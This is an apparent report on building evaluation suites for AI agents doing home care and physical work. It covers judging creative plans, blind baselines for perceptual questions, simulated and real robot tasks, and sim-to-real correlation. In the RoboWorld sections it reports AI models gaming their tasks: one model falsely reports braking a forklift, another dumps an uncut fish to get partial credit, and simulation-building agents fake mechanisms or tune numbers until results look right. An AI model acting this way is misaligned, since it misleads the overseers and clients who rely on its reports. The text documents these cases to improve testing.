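Part of the sameness in models' creative writing comes from how people ask for it. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that asking a model for several answers along with their probabilities made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did. A tester therefore has to give every agent the same request, and should word it as an aide would.

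How much variety matters depends on the job. A home care client needs only one good plan for a given visit, and she loses nothing if another client does the same activity. But the aide will be back the next week, so a creative task for home care could ask for a plan for each of six visits to the same client and measure how much the plans vary.

### Who should judge the activity plan

Amabile's procedure calls for judges who know the field, which here means experienced aides and therapists who run activities for older people. They can tell that a plan will take two hours instead of 40 minutes, or that the client will need to stand up to reach the table. They may be worse at predicting what would bore her, so a panel of ten could include six such professionals and four people in their eighties who need help at home themselves.

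The daughter shouldn't judge alone, since she might prefer whatever keeps her mother clean and quiet. The client would be the best judge after trying an activity, but she can't try 300 of them. The panel could choose a few plans for volunteers to try with an aide present, and the tester could compare the volunteers' enjoyment with the panel's ratings.

### Copied ideas and polished work

A plan may look original only because the judges have never seen its source. One check is to search for long runs of identical words. A broader check, used in *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024), is to measure how much of a text a program can piece together from passages on the web. By this measure, professional authors' writing was on average 66% more original than language models'.

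Such searches are worse at finding borrowed ideas that have been reworded, so a person should also spend a few minutes looking for the sources of the highest-rated plans. Another check is to change the client's profile. If the agent still proposes the map when she has no grandson and has never left her home town, it is not inventing anything for her.

RLI keeps 230 of its projects private and blocks sites that show some of the professionals' work. This makes it harder for an agent to copy the reference answer, but an agent asked to design a logo could still copy somebody else's.

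Judges may also reward polish. In one RLI project, a client wanted a bathroom redesign, with a 3D model and realistic pictures. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge could discover this only by opening the model.

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human judges with an AI agent that opens and inspects the project files. It calibrated this judge on older models, then applied it to two newer ones. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it may be useful for comparing agents, but not for estimating how much of their work a client would accept.

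For design work, the tester can give judges the source files and enough time to open them. For the activity plan, an editor can rewrite every plan in the same plain style before the panel sees it. The tester can also add two test plans without telling the panel: a well-written plan for an afternoon of potting herbs, though the client hates gardening, and a clumsily written version of the home-town map. If the panel prefers the herbs, it is probably judging the prose.

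## Building perceptual tasks

The suite for aides, electricians and event planners needs 30 perceptual tasks, more than for any other skill group. The difficulty in writing a question about a photograph is making sure that an agent needs the photograph to answer it and must do more than name what is in it.

### What there is to perceive

Recognizing an object, such as a walking frame, is the simplest kind of perception. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2026) evaluated 28 models for their *Annual Report on the Image Understanding Capabilities of Large Multimodal Models* and consider basic image recognition largely mastered. A tester will therefore learn very little from a task that only requires an agent to say whether there is a walking frame in the picture.

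Judging position and distance is harder. The frame by the window may be two steps from the bed or five, and a photograph shows this only indirectly. Following change over time takes at least two pictures or a video.

Unlike a system that labels pictures, an agent also has to decide where to look next. In the client's bedroom, it has to decide whether to check behind the door and whether to open the pill box or just glance at it. According to *AgentVista* (2026), questions about a fixed picture do not test whether an agent can choose actions and check intermediate results. *The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the skill as deciding what visual evidence to acquire before answering. Even experts sometimes fail at this. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) cites research on chest X-rays in which radiologists had never looked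 directly at about 30% of the nodules they missed.

### The blind baseline

To find out whether a task requires perception, the tester runs it without the images or sounds. The resulting score is the blind baseline.

Suppose a designer has written 200 questions about photographs of homes, each with four options. Guessing would get about 50 right and would rarely get more than 62. A model gets 150 right with the photographs and 80 without them, so some questions must give their answers away. If the model knows the answers to k questions without looking and guesses the rest, then

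k + (200 − k) / 4 = 80,

which gives k = 40.

To find those 40, the designer has five models from different companies answer every question without the photographs, and flags each question that at least four of them get right. If the models guessed independently, they would get enough right by chance to flag 1.6% of the other 160 questions, or two or three. *DatBench* (2026) used 27 models for the same check and set a higher threshold for multiple-choice questions, where guessing helps more.

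Say the designer flags 42 questions, rewrites 30 and drops 12:

| | Questions | Guessing | Without photographs | With photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 | 50 (25%) | 80 (40%) | 150 (75%) |
| After | 188 | 47 (25%) | 49 (26%) | 129 (69%) |

The score with photographs is lower than before, but seeing them now accounts for 43 points of it, up from 35. The second blind run should use a sixth model, because the designer has removed the questions on which the first five did well.

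*MMGist* (2026) gives two main reasons why models can answer questions without seeing the image. The wording may leave only one plausible answer, as when the options for what is on the nightstand are a glass of water, a ladder, a bicycle and a lawnmower. Or the question may test general knowledge, such as how many compartments a weekly pill box has. The problem affects well-known suites. Without images, models got 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a test of expert knowledge. This was much less of a problem in *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a suite about video from wearable cameras. A small model that saw only the text got 23.8% of 1,017 questions right, slightly less than chance, though a larger model might know more.

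A blind run can also miss patterns that a model could learn. In VSI-Bench, a suite about space in videos, more than half of the counting questions have the answer 2. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang et al., 2025) looks for such patterns by splitting a suite's questions into five parts and testing a text-only model on each part after training it on the other four. Before training, the model scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2 on MMStar, so an ordinary blind run would have made the two suites look equally safe. After training, it scored 39.1 on the VSI-Bench questions but only 29.5 on MMStar, whose designers had already filtered out questions that models could answer blind.

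Removing questions can also unbalance a suite. Brown and colleagues used hand-written filters to remove 54% of VSI-Bench. This widened the gap between a trained model's scores with and without video from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing as many questions at random left the gap unchanged. But the filters also removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2% of the easy ones. Designers who want to keep a suite balanced should rewrite questions where possible instead of removing them.

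*Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish suite, adds the opposite check, in which the model gets the image and the answer options but no question. If the model still answers correctly, perhaps only one of the options appears in the image.

### Noticing what has changed in the client's room

For the morning visit, the tester furnishes a room, photographs it, moves some objects by hand and photographs it again. Editing the photographs would be quicker, but an agent might then find the change from traces of the editing.

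Some of the changes should matter, such as a walking frame moved out of reach of the bed or a heater placed against the curtain. Others should be harmless, such as a different mug or a newspaper on the chair. The agent is told to write the visit note and include anything the nurse should know, but is not told that anything has changed.

Suppose there are 30 pairs of visits. Twenty contain one change that matters, and all 30 contain three that don't, which makes 20 important changes and 90 harmless ones. A miss is an important change that the agent leaves out of its note, and a false alarm is a harmless one that it reports as a concern:

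| Agent | Misses | False alarms | Changes judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports nothing | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 90 (0%) | 82% |
| Reports every change | 0 of 20 (0%) | 90 of 90 (100%) | 18% |
| Reports selectively | 5 of 20 (25%) | 9 of 90 (10%) | 87% |

An agent that never notices anything scores 82% in the last column, almost as high as one that catches three quarters of the dangers. The tester should therefore publish misses and false alarms separately, and count reports of changes that never happened as a third kind of error. Nurses can say how many needless reports they would accept for each danger caught.

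Models do sometimes default to reporting nothing. Zhang and colleagues included two tasks in which a model must name the parts that differ between two panels. At its three highest reasoning-effort settings, GPT-5.5 answered "none" almost every time, so it missed every difference and raised no false alarms.

The tester should also run the task with only the second set of photographs. An agent that still reports the heater has recognized a hazard, which is useful but doesn't require remembering the last visit. A better test of memory is a pill box that holds the same number of pills as it did two days ago. It looks normal in either photograph, and only comparing the two shows that the client has stopped taking the pills.

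A walk-through video is closer to a real visit than a pair of photographs, but the person holding the camera still decides where to look. To let the agent decide, for each visit the tester could photograph the room in five directions from each of 12 positions and let the agent request any 15 of the 60 pictures. If the agent misses a walking frame that is visible in six of the 60, the tester can check the log to see whether it requested any of those six.

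### Footage from real workplaces

Staged rooms are tidier than most workplaces. *FieldWorkArena* (Takahashi, Moteki and colleagues, 2025) uses footage from fixed cameras in a communications equipment factory and an electronics warehouse. The researchers also filmed actors in a real supermarket and convenience store in Japan, because they could not get consent from every customer. They chose the tasks partly by interviewing supervisors, consultants and sales representatives. Of the 886 tasks, 711 are perceptual, such as checking whether workers are wearing the protective equipment a manual requires, or estimating how far apart two objects are or how long a job took.

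The scoring gives partial credit for near misses:

S = 0.5 × C + 0.5 × N.

C is 1 if a language model judges the answer correct or partly correct, and 0 otherwise. N measures how close the agent's number is to the true value. For distances, it falls from 1 for an exact answer to 0 for an error of 50%. If two pallets are 12 feet apart and the agent says 15, the error is 25%, so N is 0.5 and an answer judged partly correct scores 0.75. The published formula for durations gives more points for larger errors, presumably because a "1 −" is missing, so it needs correcting before reuse.

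People scored 0.74 on a random sample of the perceptual tasks. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 0.35 and GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, scored 0.52. GPT-5.2 was released in December 2025, so current models may do considerably better. The human score is low for tasks that supervisors consider routine. Some of the reference answers may be debatable, because the annotators estimated distances by using objects of familiar size for scale instead of measuring them.

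The models also saw little of the longer videos. Takahashi and colleagues gave them at most 30 frames per video, or one every ten seconds for a five-minute video. A worker can take off a glove and put it back on between frames.

### Detail, space and video

Several suites from 2025 and 2026 test visual skills that people find easy. *BabyVision* has 388 questions that require almost no knowledge of language, such as counting blocks or tracing a line through a tangle. Zhang and colleagues built ActiveVision to test active looking. In its 85 questions, the viewer counts regions in an aerial picture, follows a rope through its crossings or compares shapes. No short description of the picture contains the answer.

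*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) tests what people infer from a scene, using 288 images and 234 videos. Typical questions are whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why a man stopped running after a bus. Reviewers kept 522 of 3,466 questions, rejecting any that a sharp close-up would answer or that they disagreed on. The answers are free text, which leaves less room for guessing. Without the pictures, the best model's score fell to 6.6%.

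| Suite from | People | Best model without tools | Best model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BabyVision* | 94.1% | 49.7% (Gemini 3 Pro, at release) | 90.5% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 96.1% | 10.6% (GPT-5.5) | 50.6% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Guo and colleagues | 93.1% | 53.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | 59.3% (GPT-6 Astra, on 388 of the tasks) |

BabyVision is the clearest case of an "unsolved" result that no longer holds. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that at its release in early 2026, no model got more than 20.5% of the block-counting questions right. Models that can also run Python code now come close to the average adult. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports a score of 85.7% for Kimi K3, and Claude Fable 5 scores 90.5% in the same comparison, which ProPakistani reproduced. Running code probably accounts for some of the gain, so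 it is unclear how much the models' vision has improved.

Models have also improved on *ZeroBench*, whose designers chose questions that every leading model failed in 2025. A year later, the best model answered 19% of the questions correctly in at least one of five tries, but only 6% in all five. In Moonshot AI's comparison, Claude Fable 5 answered 23% correctly in at least one of five tries, and 46% with Python.

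The other two gaps were still wide when measured in July and October 2026. But ActiveVision is a small test, with three human participants and five questions of each type.

For the aide's job, one of the narrower results in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* matters more than the overall score. On questions about whether something is within reach, GPT-6 Astra got only 22% right, while Claude Opus 5.5 got 59%, despite scoring nine points lower overall. There were few questions of this kind, so the exact figures are uncertain, but an agency that chose its agent by overall score might get one that cannot tell whether the client can reach her walking frame.

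### Zooming, cropping and writing code

A model that can run code can enlarge part of a picture, adjust the contrast or count areas of one color. Guo and colleagues tested four combinations of model and tools, and the tools raised the scores by 5 to 20 points. The agents overlooked fewer clues and mistook fewer objects. But they misread depth about as often (102 errors without the tools and 101 with them), for example by judging two overlapping objects to be at the same distance. Enlarging a flat picture adds no information about depth, which an agent in the room could get by stepping to the side.

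Tools helped more on ActiveVision, where the best agent solved about half of the questions. They helped most with comparing shapes, which a program can do by measuring, and least with following a path. In one maze, the agent's program misclassified a shaded hedge as a corridor, and the agent accepted the resulting route. Looking at the picture it had just drawn would have exposed the mistake. The agents took 12 to 15 minutes and cost $2.74 to $7.63 per question, while people took about half a minute.

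Whether to allow tools depends on what the suite is for. An agency wants to know whether the agent will notice the walking frame by any means, so its test should include the tools the agent will have on the job and set a time limit. A researcher who wants to measure the model's visual perception should run the same tasks without tools. Both should report the number of video frames, since GPT-6 Astra gained 17.9 points on the videos in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* when its limit rose from 10 frames to 500.

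### Perceiving a screen and perceiving a room

Computer tasks also involve perception. *OS-MAP* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) gave agents 416 everyday computer tasks with screenshots as their only view. To keep the setup simple and widely applicable, it left out the text list of buttons and menus that many programs can supply, so the agent has to find every button by sight. The best agent completed 11.4% of the tasks in July 2025, but this is a poor guide to current agents. OpenAI says in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model can handle "the most demanding professional work" on a computer.

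Agents have also become good at exploring simple worlds on a screen. In ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, an agent must discover the rules by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between steps. The same model failed nearly half the questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*.

A screen is easier to perceive than a room because it is flat and evenly lit, and someone designed it for people to read. Scrolling down always reveals the same content. In the client's bedroom, the bed hides half the floor, the light changes during the morning, and the agent has to walk to the door to look behind it. A high score on screenshots is therefore weak evidence that an agent would notice a walking frame by the window.

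### Sound and touch

Few perceptual suites test hearing. Guo and colleagues removed the sound from all their videos, and FieldWorkArena supplies images, video frames and documents. Moonshot AI reports a score of 90% on the video suite Video-MME, but with subtitles, which turn the speech into text. *SuperMemory-VQA* is an exception because its questions draw on both sound and sight.

An aide learns a lot by listening. The tester could record two visits to the client's kitchen and plant sounds that matter among harmless ones such as the radio. The important sounds might include a smoke alarm chirping for a new battery or the client breathing harder than last week. The blind baseline then needs two runs, one with no sound and one with a written transcript. If an agent does as well with the transcript as with the recording, the task tests its understanding of words rather than its hearing.

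Touch is even harder to test. The aide feels whether the bath water is too hot, whether a towel is still damp and whether the client is gripping her arm more tightly than usual. A camera or microphone can record a scene for many agents to study later, but what a hand feels depends on where it touches and how hard it presses. A tester could give the agent readings from a temperature or pressure sensor, but someone else would have chosen where to put the sensor. A test of active touch has to give the agent a hand it can move, on a real robot or in a simulation.

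## Building physical tasks in simulation and on real robots

Folding a dry towel on an empty table and pulling a damp one out of a full basket both count as laundry, but a robot may manage only the first. The designer of a physical task therefore has to specify many details that nobody would mention to a human helper, such as how wet the towel is and how long the robot may take. The designer also has to choose between running the task in simulation, where it can restart in seconds, and running it on a real robot, which has to handle a physical towel.

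### What makes a physical task hard

Most of the difficulty comes from five factors:

| Factor | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A plate | A damp towel |
| Movement | Lifting a cup with one arm | Holding a jar with one arm while the other unscrews the lid |
| Clutter | An empty counter | A counter with 25 other things on it |
| Precision | Putting an egg in a pan | Plugging in the toaster |
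| Time limit | None | Before the egg burns |

A failure is easier to explain if the designer varies one factor at a time. *ManipulationNet* (Chen, Kimble and colleagues, 2026) varies the precision a task requires. A robot has to push steel pegs of five shapes into matching holes. Each shape has four holes, with clearances of 3, 1, 0.1 and 0.02 mm. If the robot succeeds at 1 mm and fails at 0.1 mm, the tester knows roughly how accurate it is. The board is made of transparent acrylic, which is hard to detect with cameras, so a robot that fails even at 3 mm may have a vision problem instead.

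Unfamiliar surroundings can matter more than any of the five. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 policies, the trained programs that choose a robot's next movement, in simulation. The policy that did best in familiar scenes scored 22.0 out of 100 there, but only 1.6 after the testers changed the background, lighting, objects and clutter. A suite that always uses the same kitchen would not detect this drop.

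### Testing one function or a whole task

A function test checks one physical skill, such as grasping. ManipulationNet consists mainly of such tests because they are short, their results are clear, and the tester can usually tell why a robot failed. In its grasping test, the robot moves five household objects from a table into a box, one by one. The tester records the share of objects removed, the share of grasps that succeed and the time taken. A robot that needs ten grasps for the five objects removes 100% of them with a grasp success rate of 50%, which might be acceptable for clothes pegs but not for eggs.

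Testing a whole task can reveal failures that occur between steps. In one RoboDojo task, a robot must pass a key from one arm to the other and insert it in a lock. When the handover fails, many policies continue with the insertion anyway. A robot doing household tasks may skip a step and then be unable to open the fridge with both hands full. Separate tests of grasping and opening doors would not reveal either problem.

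X Square Robot, a robotics company, tries to get both kinds of information from the same attempt. Its *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes 44 simulated tasks, each divided into stages. A stage counts only after the stages it depends on are complete. For breakfast, the robot would have to cook the egg before serving it counted, but it could make the toast before or after the egg. The tester can see how often the robot completes each stage. Function tests are still needed, because if the robot never opens the fridge, the tester learns nothing about how it handles eggs.

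Most of the 22 physical tasks in the suite for aides, electricians and event planners should probably be whole tasks, with a few function tests for shared actions such as holding something fragile. Even the whole tasks will be short compared with a day's work. The AEI Team's survey of the field, *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), found no evidence of robots working unattended for long periods across a broad range of tasks.

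### Writing breakfast as a list of conditions

Suppose the instruction is "Make the client a boiled egg and toast, and put them on the table with a glass of water." A simulator keeps track of the position and condition of every object, so the designer can write the goal as a list of conditions on the final state:

| Condition | True at the start? |
|---|---|
| The egg is cooked | No |
| The bread is toasted | No |
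| The egg and the toast are on the same plate | No |
| The plate is on the table | No |
| An upright glass on the table holds 150 to 250 ml of water | No |
| The stove is off | Yes |
| The fridge is closed | Yes |
| There is no food or water on the floor | Yes |

The list doesn't prescribe a method, so the robot can work in any order. But if the score is the share of conditions that are true at the end, a robot that does nothing gets 3 out of 8, while one that boils the egg but leaves the stove on and the fridge open gets only 2. Aggarwal and Welleck fixed the same problem in a barcode-scanning task in RoboWorld, their suite of simulated physical work, after a check showed that an untouched shelf scored higher than a partly scanned one. For breakfast, the designer can give partial credit only for the first five conditions and require the other three for full success.

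The final state also doesn't show what happened during the attempt. The robot may have dropped the toast and put it back on the plate, or swung a pan of boiling water past the client's shoulder. The designer therefore needs conditions that apply throughout the attempt. For example, the food must never touch the floor, and nothing hot may come within half a meter of the client.

### Ten criteria for a simulation

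These conditions mean little if the simulated egg doesn't behave like an egg. Aggarwal and Welleck set out ten criteria that every simulation in RoboWorld has to meet. The right-hand column applies them to the client's kitchen:

| Criterion | In the client's kitchen |
|---|---|
| The physics is realistic enough for the task | The egg cracks if the gripper squeezes too hard |
| The scene looks real | Ideally, a model can't tell a picture of the kitchen from a photograph |
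| The scene and tasks match real work | The robot makes a breakfast that an aide would make |
| Physical values come from evidence where it exists | The designer looks up the weight of an egg |
| Objects move and settle realistically | A plate stays where the robot puts it |
| Every action the task requires is possible | The gripper can hold the egg without breaking it |
| The simulation is fast enough | Testers can afford thousands of attempts |
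| Testers can change the robot and the scene | The pan can be in a different cupboard |
| A report documents the design and its sources | Others can check the friction of the pan |
| No permitted movement breaks the physics | Pressing the pan against the stove doesn't launch it across the room |

The builder may use a phantom force, meaning one that no robot applies, to show that an action is possible. In a whiteboard task, for example, the robot's hand holds a marker while a phantom force pulls off the cap. Aggarwal and Welleck allow this because they want tasks that no current model can complete. But showing that each action is possible doesn't show that any robot could do them all in sequence.

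### Agents that build and audit simulations

AI agents write the simulations. One agent researches the work, builds the scene in code and collects evidence, such as videos and physical measurements, that the scene meets the criteria. Four other agents then read the code, repeat the experiments and report problems. One of them tries to break the simulation using only movements the robot is allowed to make. The first agent fixes the problems, and the cycle runs three times.

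The audits are necessary because the agents that build the simulations take shortcuts. They may replace a missing mechanism with an animation or adjust numbers until the result looks right. In one kitchen simulation, sauce leaked through the steel wall of a tilted pan. In a football simulation, a ball pressed into the turf shot out at high speed without the robot touching it. The agent that tries to break the simulations found a defect in about three quarters of them.

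The builder and auditors were all Claude Opus 5.5, so they may share mistaken beliefs about things such as how butter melts. Comparing the simulation with real measurements is a better safeguard. For example, the simulated wine bottle empties at the rate measured for a real one. In a blind comparison, RoboWorld's physics beat the best earlier simulators 76% of the time, but the judge was also Claude Opus 5.5.

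In RoboWorld's more realistic laundry simulation, the robot can drop the cloth. Only friction holds a towel or shirt, whereas some earlier simulators attached the cloth to the gripper. The task succeeds only after the robot has made the right folds and let go.

### How a program checks a weld

One RoboWorld task starts with a steel bracket tacked to a plate. The robot has to join them with a continuous quarter-inch weld along one side. The simulator models the steel melting and solidifying, and a program then checks the result against AWS D1.1, a welding code. The weld must be continuous, fused with the steel and large enough, with limited porosity (gas bubbles in the metal) and undercut (a groove melted alongside the weld).

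A weld that passes gets a reward of 1. If it fails, the reward is proportional to the share of the required weld that is sound, so 3 good inches out of 6 earn about half the credit. The task has 10,000 variations, which shift the plate, change how far the wire sticks out of the torch, or add a draft that can blow away the shielding gas.

The auditors found an error that would have ruined the task. When the robot bumped the loose bracket, the physics engine moved the bracket, but the heat simulation left a copy in the old place. A robot could therefore weld the copy after the bracket itself had moved.

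Checks on the physical state also protect the tester from false reports. In another task, GPT-6 Astra reported that it had stopped a forklift with the brake, but the forklift had reversed into a wall. A fish-filleting task required the bones to end up in a separate pan. Claude Opus 5.5 put the whole uncut fish in that pan to try to get partial credit, and the program gave it none.

### Results in RoboWorld

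Three models controlled the robots through tools that return camera images and carry out movement commands. They had three hours per attempt:

| Model | Success, 25 test tasks | Success, 25 easier tasks | Average reward, easier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 32% | 0.48 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 24% | 0.41 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0% | 12% | 0.17 |

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged a reward of 0.06 on the test tasks, and the worst averaged 0.002. Opus received zero reward on 16 of the 25 tasks.

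Success rates also varied with the robot's body. On the easier tasks, the models succeeded 18% to 35% of the time with arms on a fixed base, and at most 20% of the time with arms on a moving base. The only success with a humanoid was in football, where Opus scored a goal by kicking the ball while the robot fell over. The comparison is rough because there were only three humanoid tasks and different robots had different tasks.

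A tester can estimate how much of the difficulty is perceptual by giving the agent the exact positions of all objects. On 11 simulations, Opus averaged a reward of 0.14 on its first attempt with ordinary robot sensors and 0.34 with access to the simulator's data. Some of the gain may have come from seeing how the task was scored, which this access also allowed. Opus still missed most of the reward, so better perception alone would not have been enough.

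### The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge

The BEHAVIOR Challenge is a competition based on BEHAVIOR-1K, whose activities Li and colleagues chose partly by asking people what they wanted robots to do. The 2026 edition has 100 simulated household tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The robot has a wheeled base and two arms. People operated it remotely to record 200 demonstrations of each task.

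An attempt scores

Q = conditions met at the end / conditions in the goal,

so it scores 1 only if the whole task is complete. The organizers average Q over several starting states of a task and then over all tasks. The time limit is 1.5 times the average length of the demonstrations. If operators needed four minutes to make breakfast, a robot would have six.

*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry that came ninth. The team, with some different members, had won in 2025. They trained a vision-language-action model, a neural network that usually turns camera images and a text instruction into robot movements. Theirs uses a learned code for each task instead of text. It averaged 0.392 over the 100 tasks, scoring at least 0.75 on 13 and zero on 8.

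One of the zeros shows how much a starting state can matter. The team's 2025 entry had scored 0.757 on that task, which involves cooking bacon. In seven of the ten starting states in 2026, the tray of bacon was on a lower fridge shelf, about 41 cm below its position in all the demonstrations. The attempts from the other three starting states also scored zero, so the lower shelf can't fully explain the result.

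For 14 tasks, the team replaced the learned policy with GPT-6 Astra. The agent looked at the camera images, measured distances and sent the robot one goal at a time, such as a position for the gripper. Beforehand, it had practiced each task from other starting states, studied the human demonstrations and written notes for itself. It averaged 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the learned policy.

Larchenko and colleagues had let the agent practice 27 tasks and picked these 14 because it did better on them in trials. In some cases, they picked a task because the learned policy scored about zero, so using the agent risked little. The comparison shows that an agent can outperform a weak policy on selected tasks, but not that it is better at housework in general. The average gain over all 100 tasks is 14 × (0.639 − 0.108) / 100, or about 0.07.

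The simulation also paused while the agent decided what to do, as RoboWorld's does. An attempt typically took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the simulated events, and cost tens of dollars. On a real stove, the egg would keep cooking while the agent thought. A suite for home care should either let the simulation run while the agent thinks or report the thinking time next to the score.

GPT-6 Astra completed none of RoboWorld's test tasks, which is consistent with its result in the BEHAVIOR Challenge. There, it had practiced with demonstrations and feedback on tasks its operators then selected. It still had trouble with pouring and precise placement, which many of RoboWorld's tasks require.

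### Comparing real robots in different laboratories

Two laboratories that both report "80% success at grasping" may have used different objects, lighting and rules, or repeated the test until it went well. ManipulationNet tries to make such results comparable without bringing the robots to one place:

1. Each laboratory receives the same objects, or the files to 3D-print them, and sets up its own robot.
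2. It points a separate camera at the scene and starts a program that registers the trial with a central server immediately. The number of trials is limited, so a laboratory can't hide its failures and report only its best attempt.
3. For the grasping test, the server sends a layout of the objects. The program projects it onto the view of the table, and a person moves the objects until they match.
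4. The server sends a one-time code, which has to be visible in the video. This rules out old recordings.
5. During the trial, the server asks for hashes of random video frames. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one byte.
6. Judges compare the uploaded video with the code, the hashes and the robot's log, and then score it by the same rules for everyone.

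Every laboratory uses its own robot, so results measure the whole system, and a high score may come from a better gripper rather than a better policy.

RoboDojo standardizes the robots and their surroundings. It has 18 real tasks, six on each of three two-armed robots, and the plans for its test station fix the positions of the arms, cameras and lights. A laboratory can build the station itself or connect its policy to an official one over the internet. Before each trial, the operator sees a transparent picture of the intended layout over the live camera image and moves the objects until the two match. Each policy gets ten trials per task. Three people score every video without knowing which policy it shows, and RoboDojo publishes the videos so that others can challenge the scores.

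The organizers also run policies on hidden layouts to discourage developers from tuning them to the published ones. They list a result as verified only if the developers release the model and the code. All 180 trials of one policy took 3.4 hours, including resets, so real tests of this kind don't have to be slow.

| | ManipulationNet | RoboDojo, real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | The laboratory's own | One of three standard models |
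| Objects and layout | Standard kit, projected layout | Standard station, overlaid picture |
| Who scores | Central judges | Three blinded evaluators |
| What a higher score means | A better robot, policy or both | A better policy on that robot |

For the client's breakfast, the kit could contain a plate, a pan, a toaster and plastic eggs that record how hard the gripper squeezes. At least some of the trials would need real eggs, because plastic ones don't crack.

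### RoboDojo's scores

These were the results on July 3, 2026. The score gives credit for completed parts of a task, and expert operators controlled the same robots remotely for comparison:

| | Best policy | Success | Score (0–100) | Operators' success | Operators' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 42 tasks | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 8.8% | 13.1 | 76.0% | 80.4 |
| Real robots, 18 tasks | π0.5 | 12.8% | 22.9 | 100% | 100 |

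The real tasks differ from the simulated ones, so the table does not show that reality is easier. In simulation, the policies did worst on eight tasks whose movements were in their training data but whose instructions were not. The best success rate on these tasks was 1.7%.

π0.5 succeeded in 21.7% of trials on one real robot and 3.3% on another, but the two robots again had different tasks. A designer who wants to know whether a policy works on several robots should test them on at least a few of the same tasks.

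Success rates also don't measure dangerous behavior. One policy, DM0, moved so erratically that the testers had to watch it closely and sometimes intervene. In a simulation, this would only have lowered its score. For a robot that works beside a frail person, sudden movements and hard contact should count as failures even if the robot gets breakfast to the table.

### How well simulated scores predict real ones

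A suite builder can test a simulation by running the same policies in it and on real robots. In *WorldComposer* (2026) and *H2RBench* (Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the simulator calculates how objects move. A newer method replaces the simulator with a video model that predicts what the robot's cameras would show after each movement. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and colleagues, 2026), unrelated to Aggarwal and Welleck's suite of the same name, uses this method, as does *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), where the video model correctly ranked eight versions of a policy.

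| Study | Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| *WorldComposer* | 4 policies on 3 tasks | 0.91 |
| *H2RBench* | 4 training methods on 4 tasks | 0.97 and 0.89, depending on the training data |
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 policies | 0.99 |
| *X2Real Technical Report* | 1 policy on 8 tasks | 0.74 for success, 0.84 for progress |

These numbers look better than they are, because simulated results can correlate highly with real ones and still rank the wrong policy first. Suppose three policies succeed in 60%, 50% and 20% of real breakfast trials and in 40%, 45% and 10% of simulated ones. The correlation is 0.93, but anyone who picks the winner in simulation gets the second-best policy, with a real success rate 10 percentage points below the best.

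Several studies therefore also report the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) explains that an ordinary rank correlation treats all wrong orderings alike, however large the real difference. MMRV takes the difference into account. For each policy i,

V(i) = the largest |R(i) − R(j)| among all policies j that the simulation places on the wrong side of i,

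where R is the real success rate. MMRV is the average of V over all policies. In the example, the simulation reverses the first two policies, so their violations are 10 points each and the third policy's is 0. The MMRV is 20 / 3, or 6.7 points.

*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) collects the published comparisons from eleven papers and calculates how much performance a wrong choice of policy could lose in the worst case. With four policies and H2RBench's correlation of 0.97, the winner in simulation could still be about 30 percentage points worse per task than the best policy. H2RBench's MMRV of 0.014 limits that loss to at most 5.6 points, because no single violation can exceed the number of policies times the average (4 × 0.014). A builder should therefore publish MMRV along with the number of policies.

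The correlation can also depend on the scoring. Jeon and colleagues' correlation of 0.99 comes from GPT-4o's scores for the predicted videos. The correlation for the same eight policies is 0.88 with a Gemini model as the judge and success rate as the measure.

X2Real's result comes from one policy, so it shows that tasks that are hard for this policy in reality also tend to be hard in simulation, but not whether the better of two policies in simulation would also be better in reality. The correlations between simulated and real results were 0.96 for success and 0.99 for progress on the five easier tasks, but lower when the three precise tasks were included. The robot put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real trials and in none of the simulated ones. In simulation, its first attempt often failed and the legs folded, and it had never learned to handle folded glasses.

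If a suite counts only successes, a simulation can appear quite accurate even when the robot behaves differently in it than in reality. The same robot put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones, but it picked up the spoon on the first try in reality and needed about ten tries in simulation.

In RoboDojo, ten policies have average scores both in simulation and on real robots, and the rank correlation between the two sets is only 0.58. InternVLA-A1 came eighth of the ten in simulation and second on the real robots. Chen, Chen and colleagues did not design the simulated and real tasks to match, so this is not a fair test of the simulator. But it shows that a general simulated ranking can be a poor guide for choosing a robot for different real work, which is what a home care agency would be doing.

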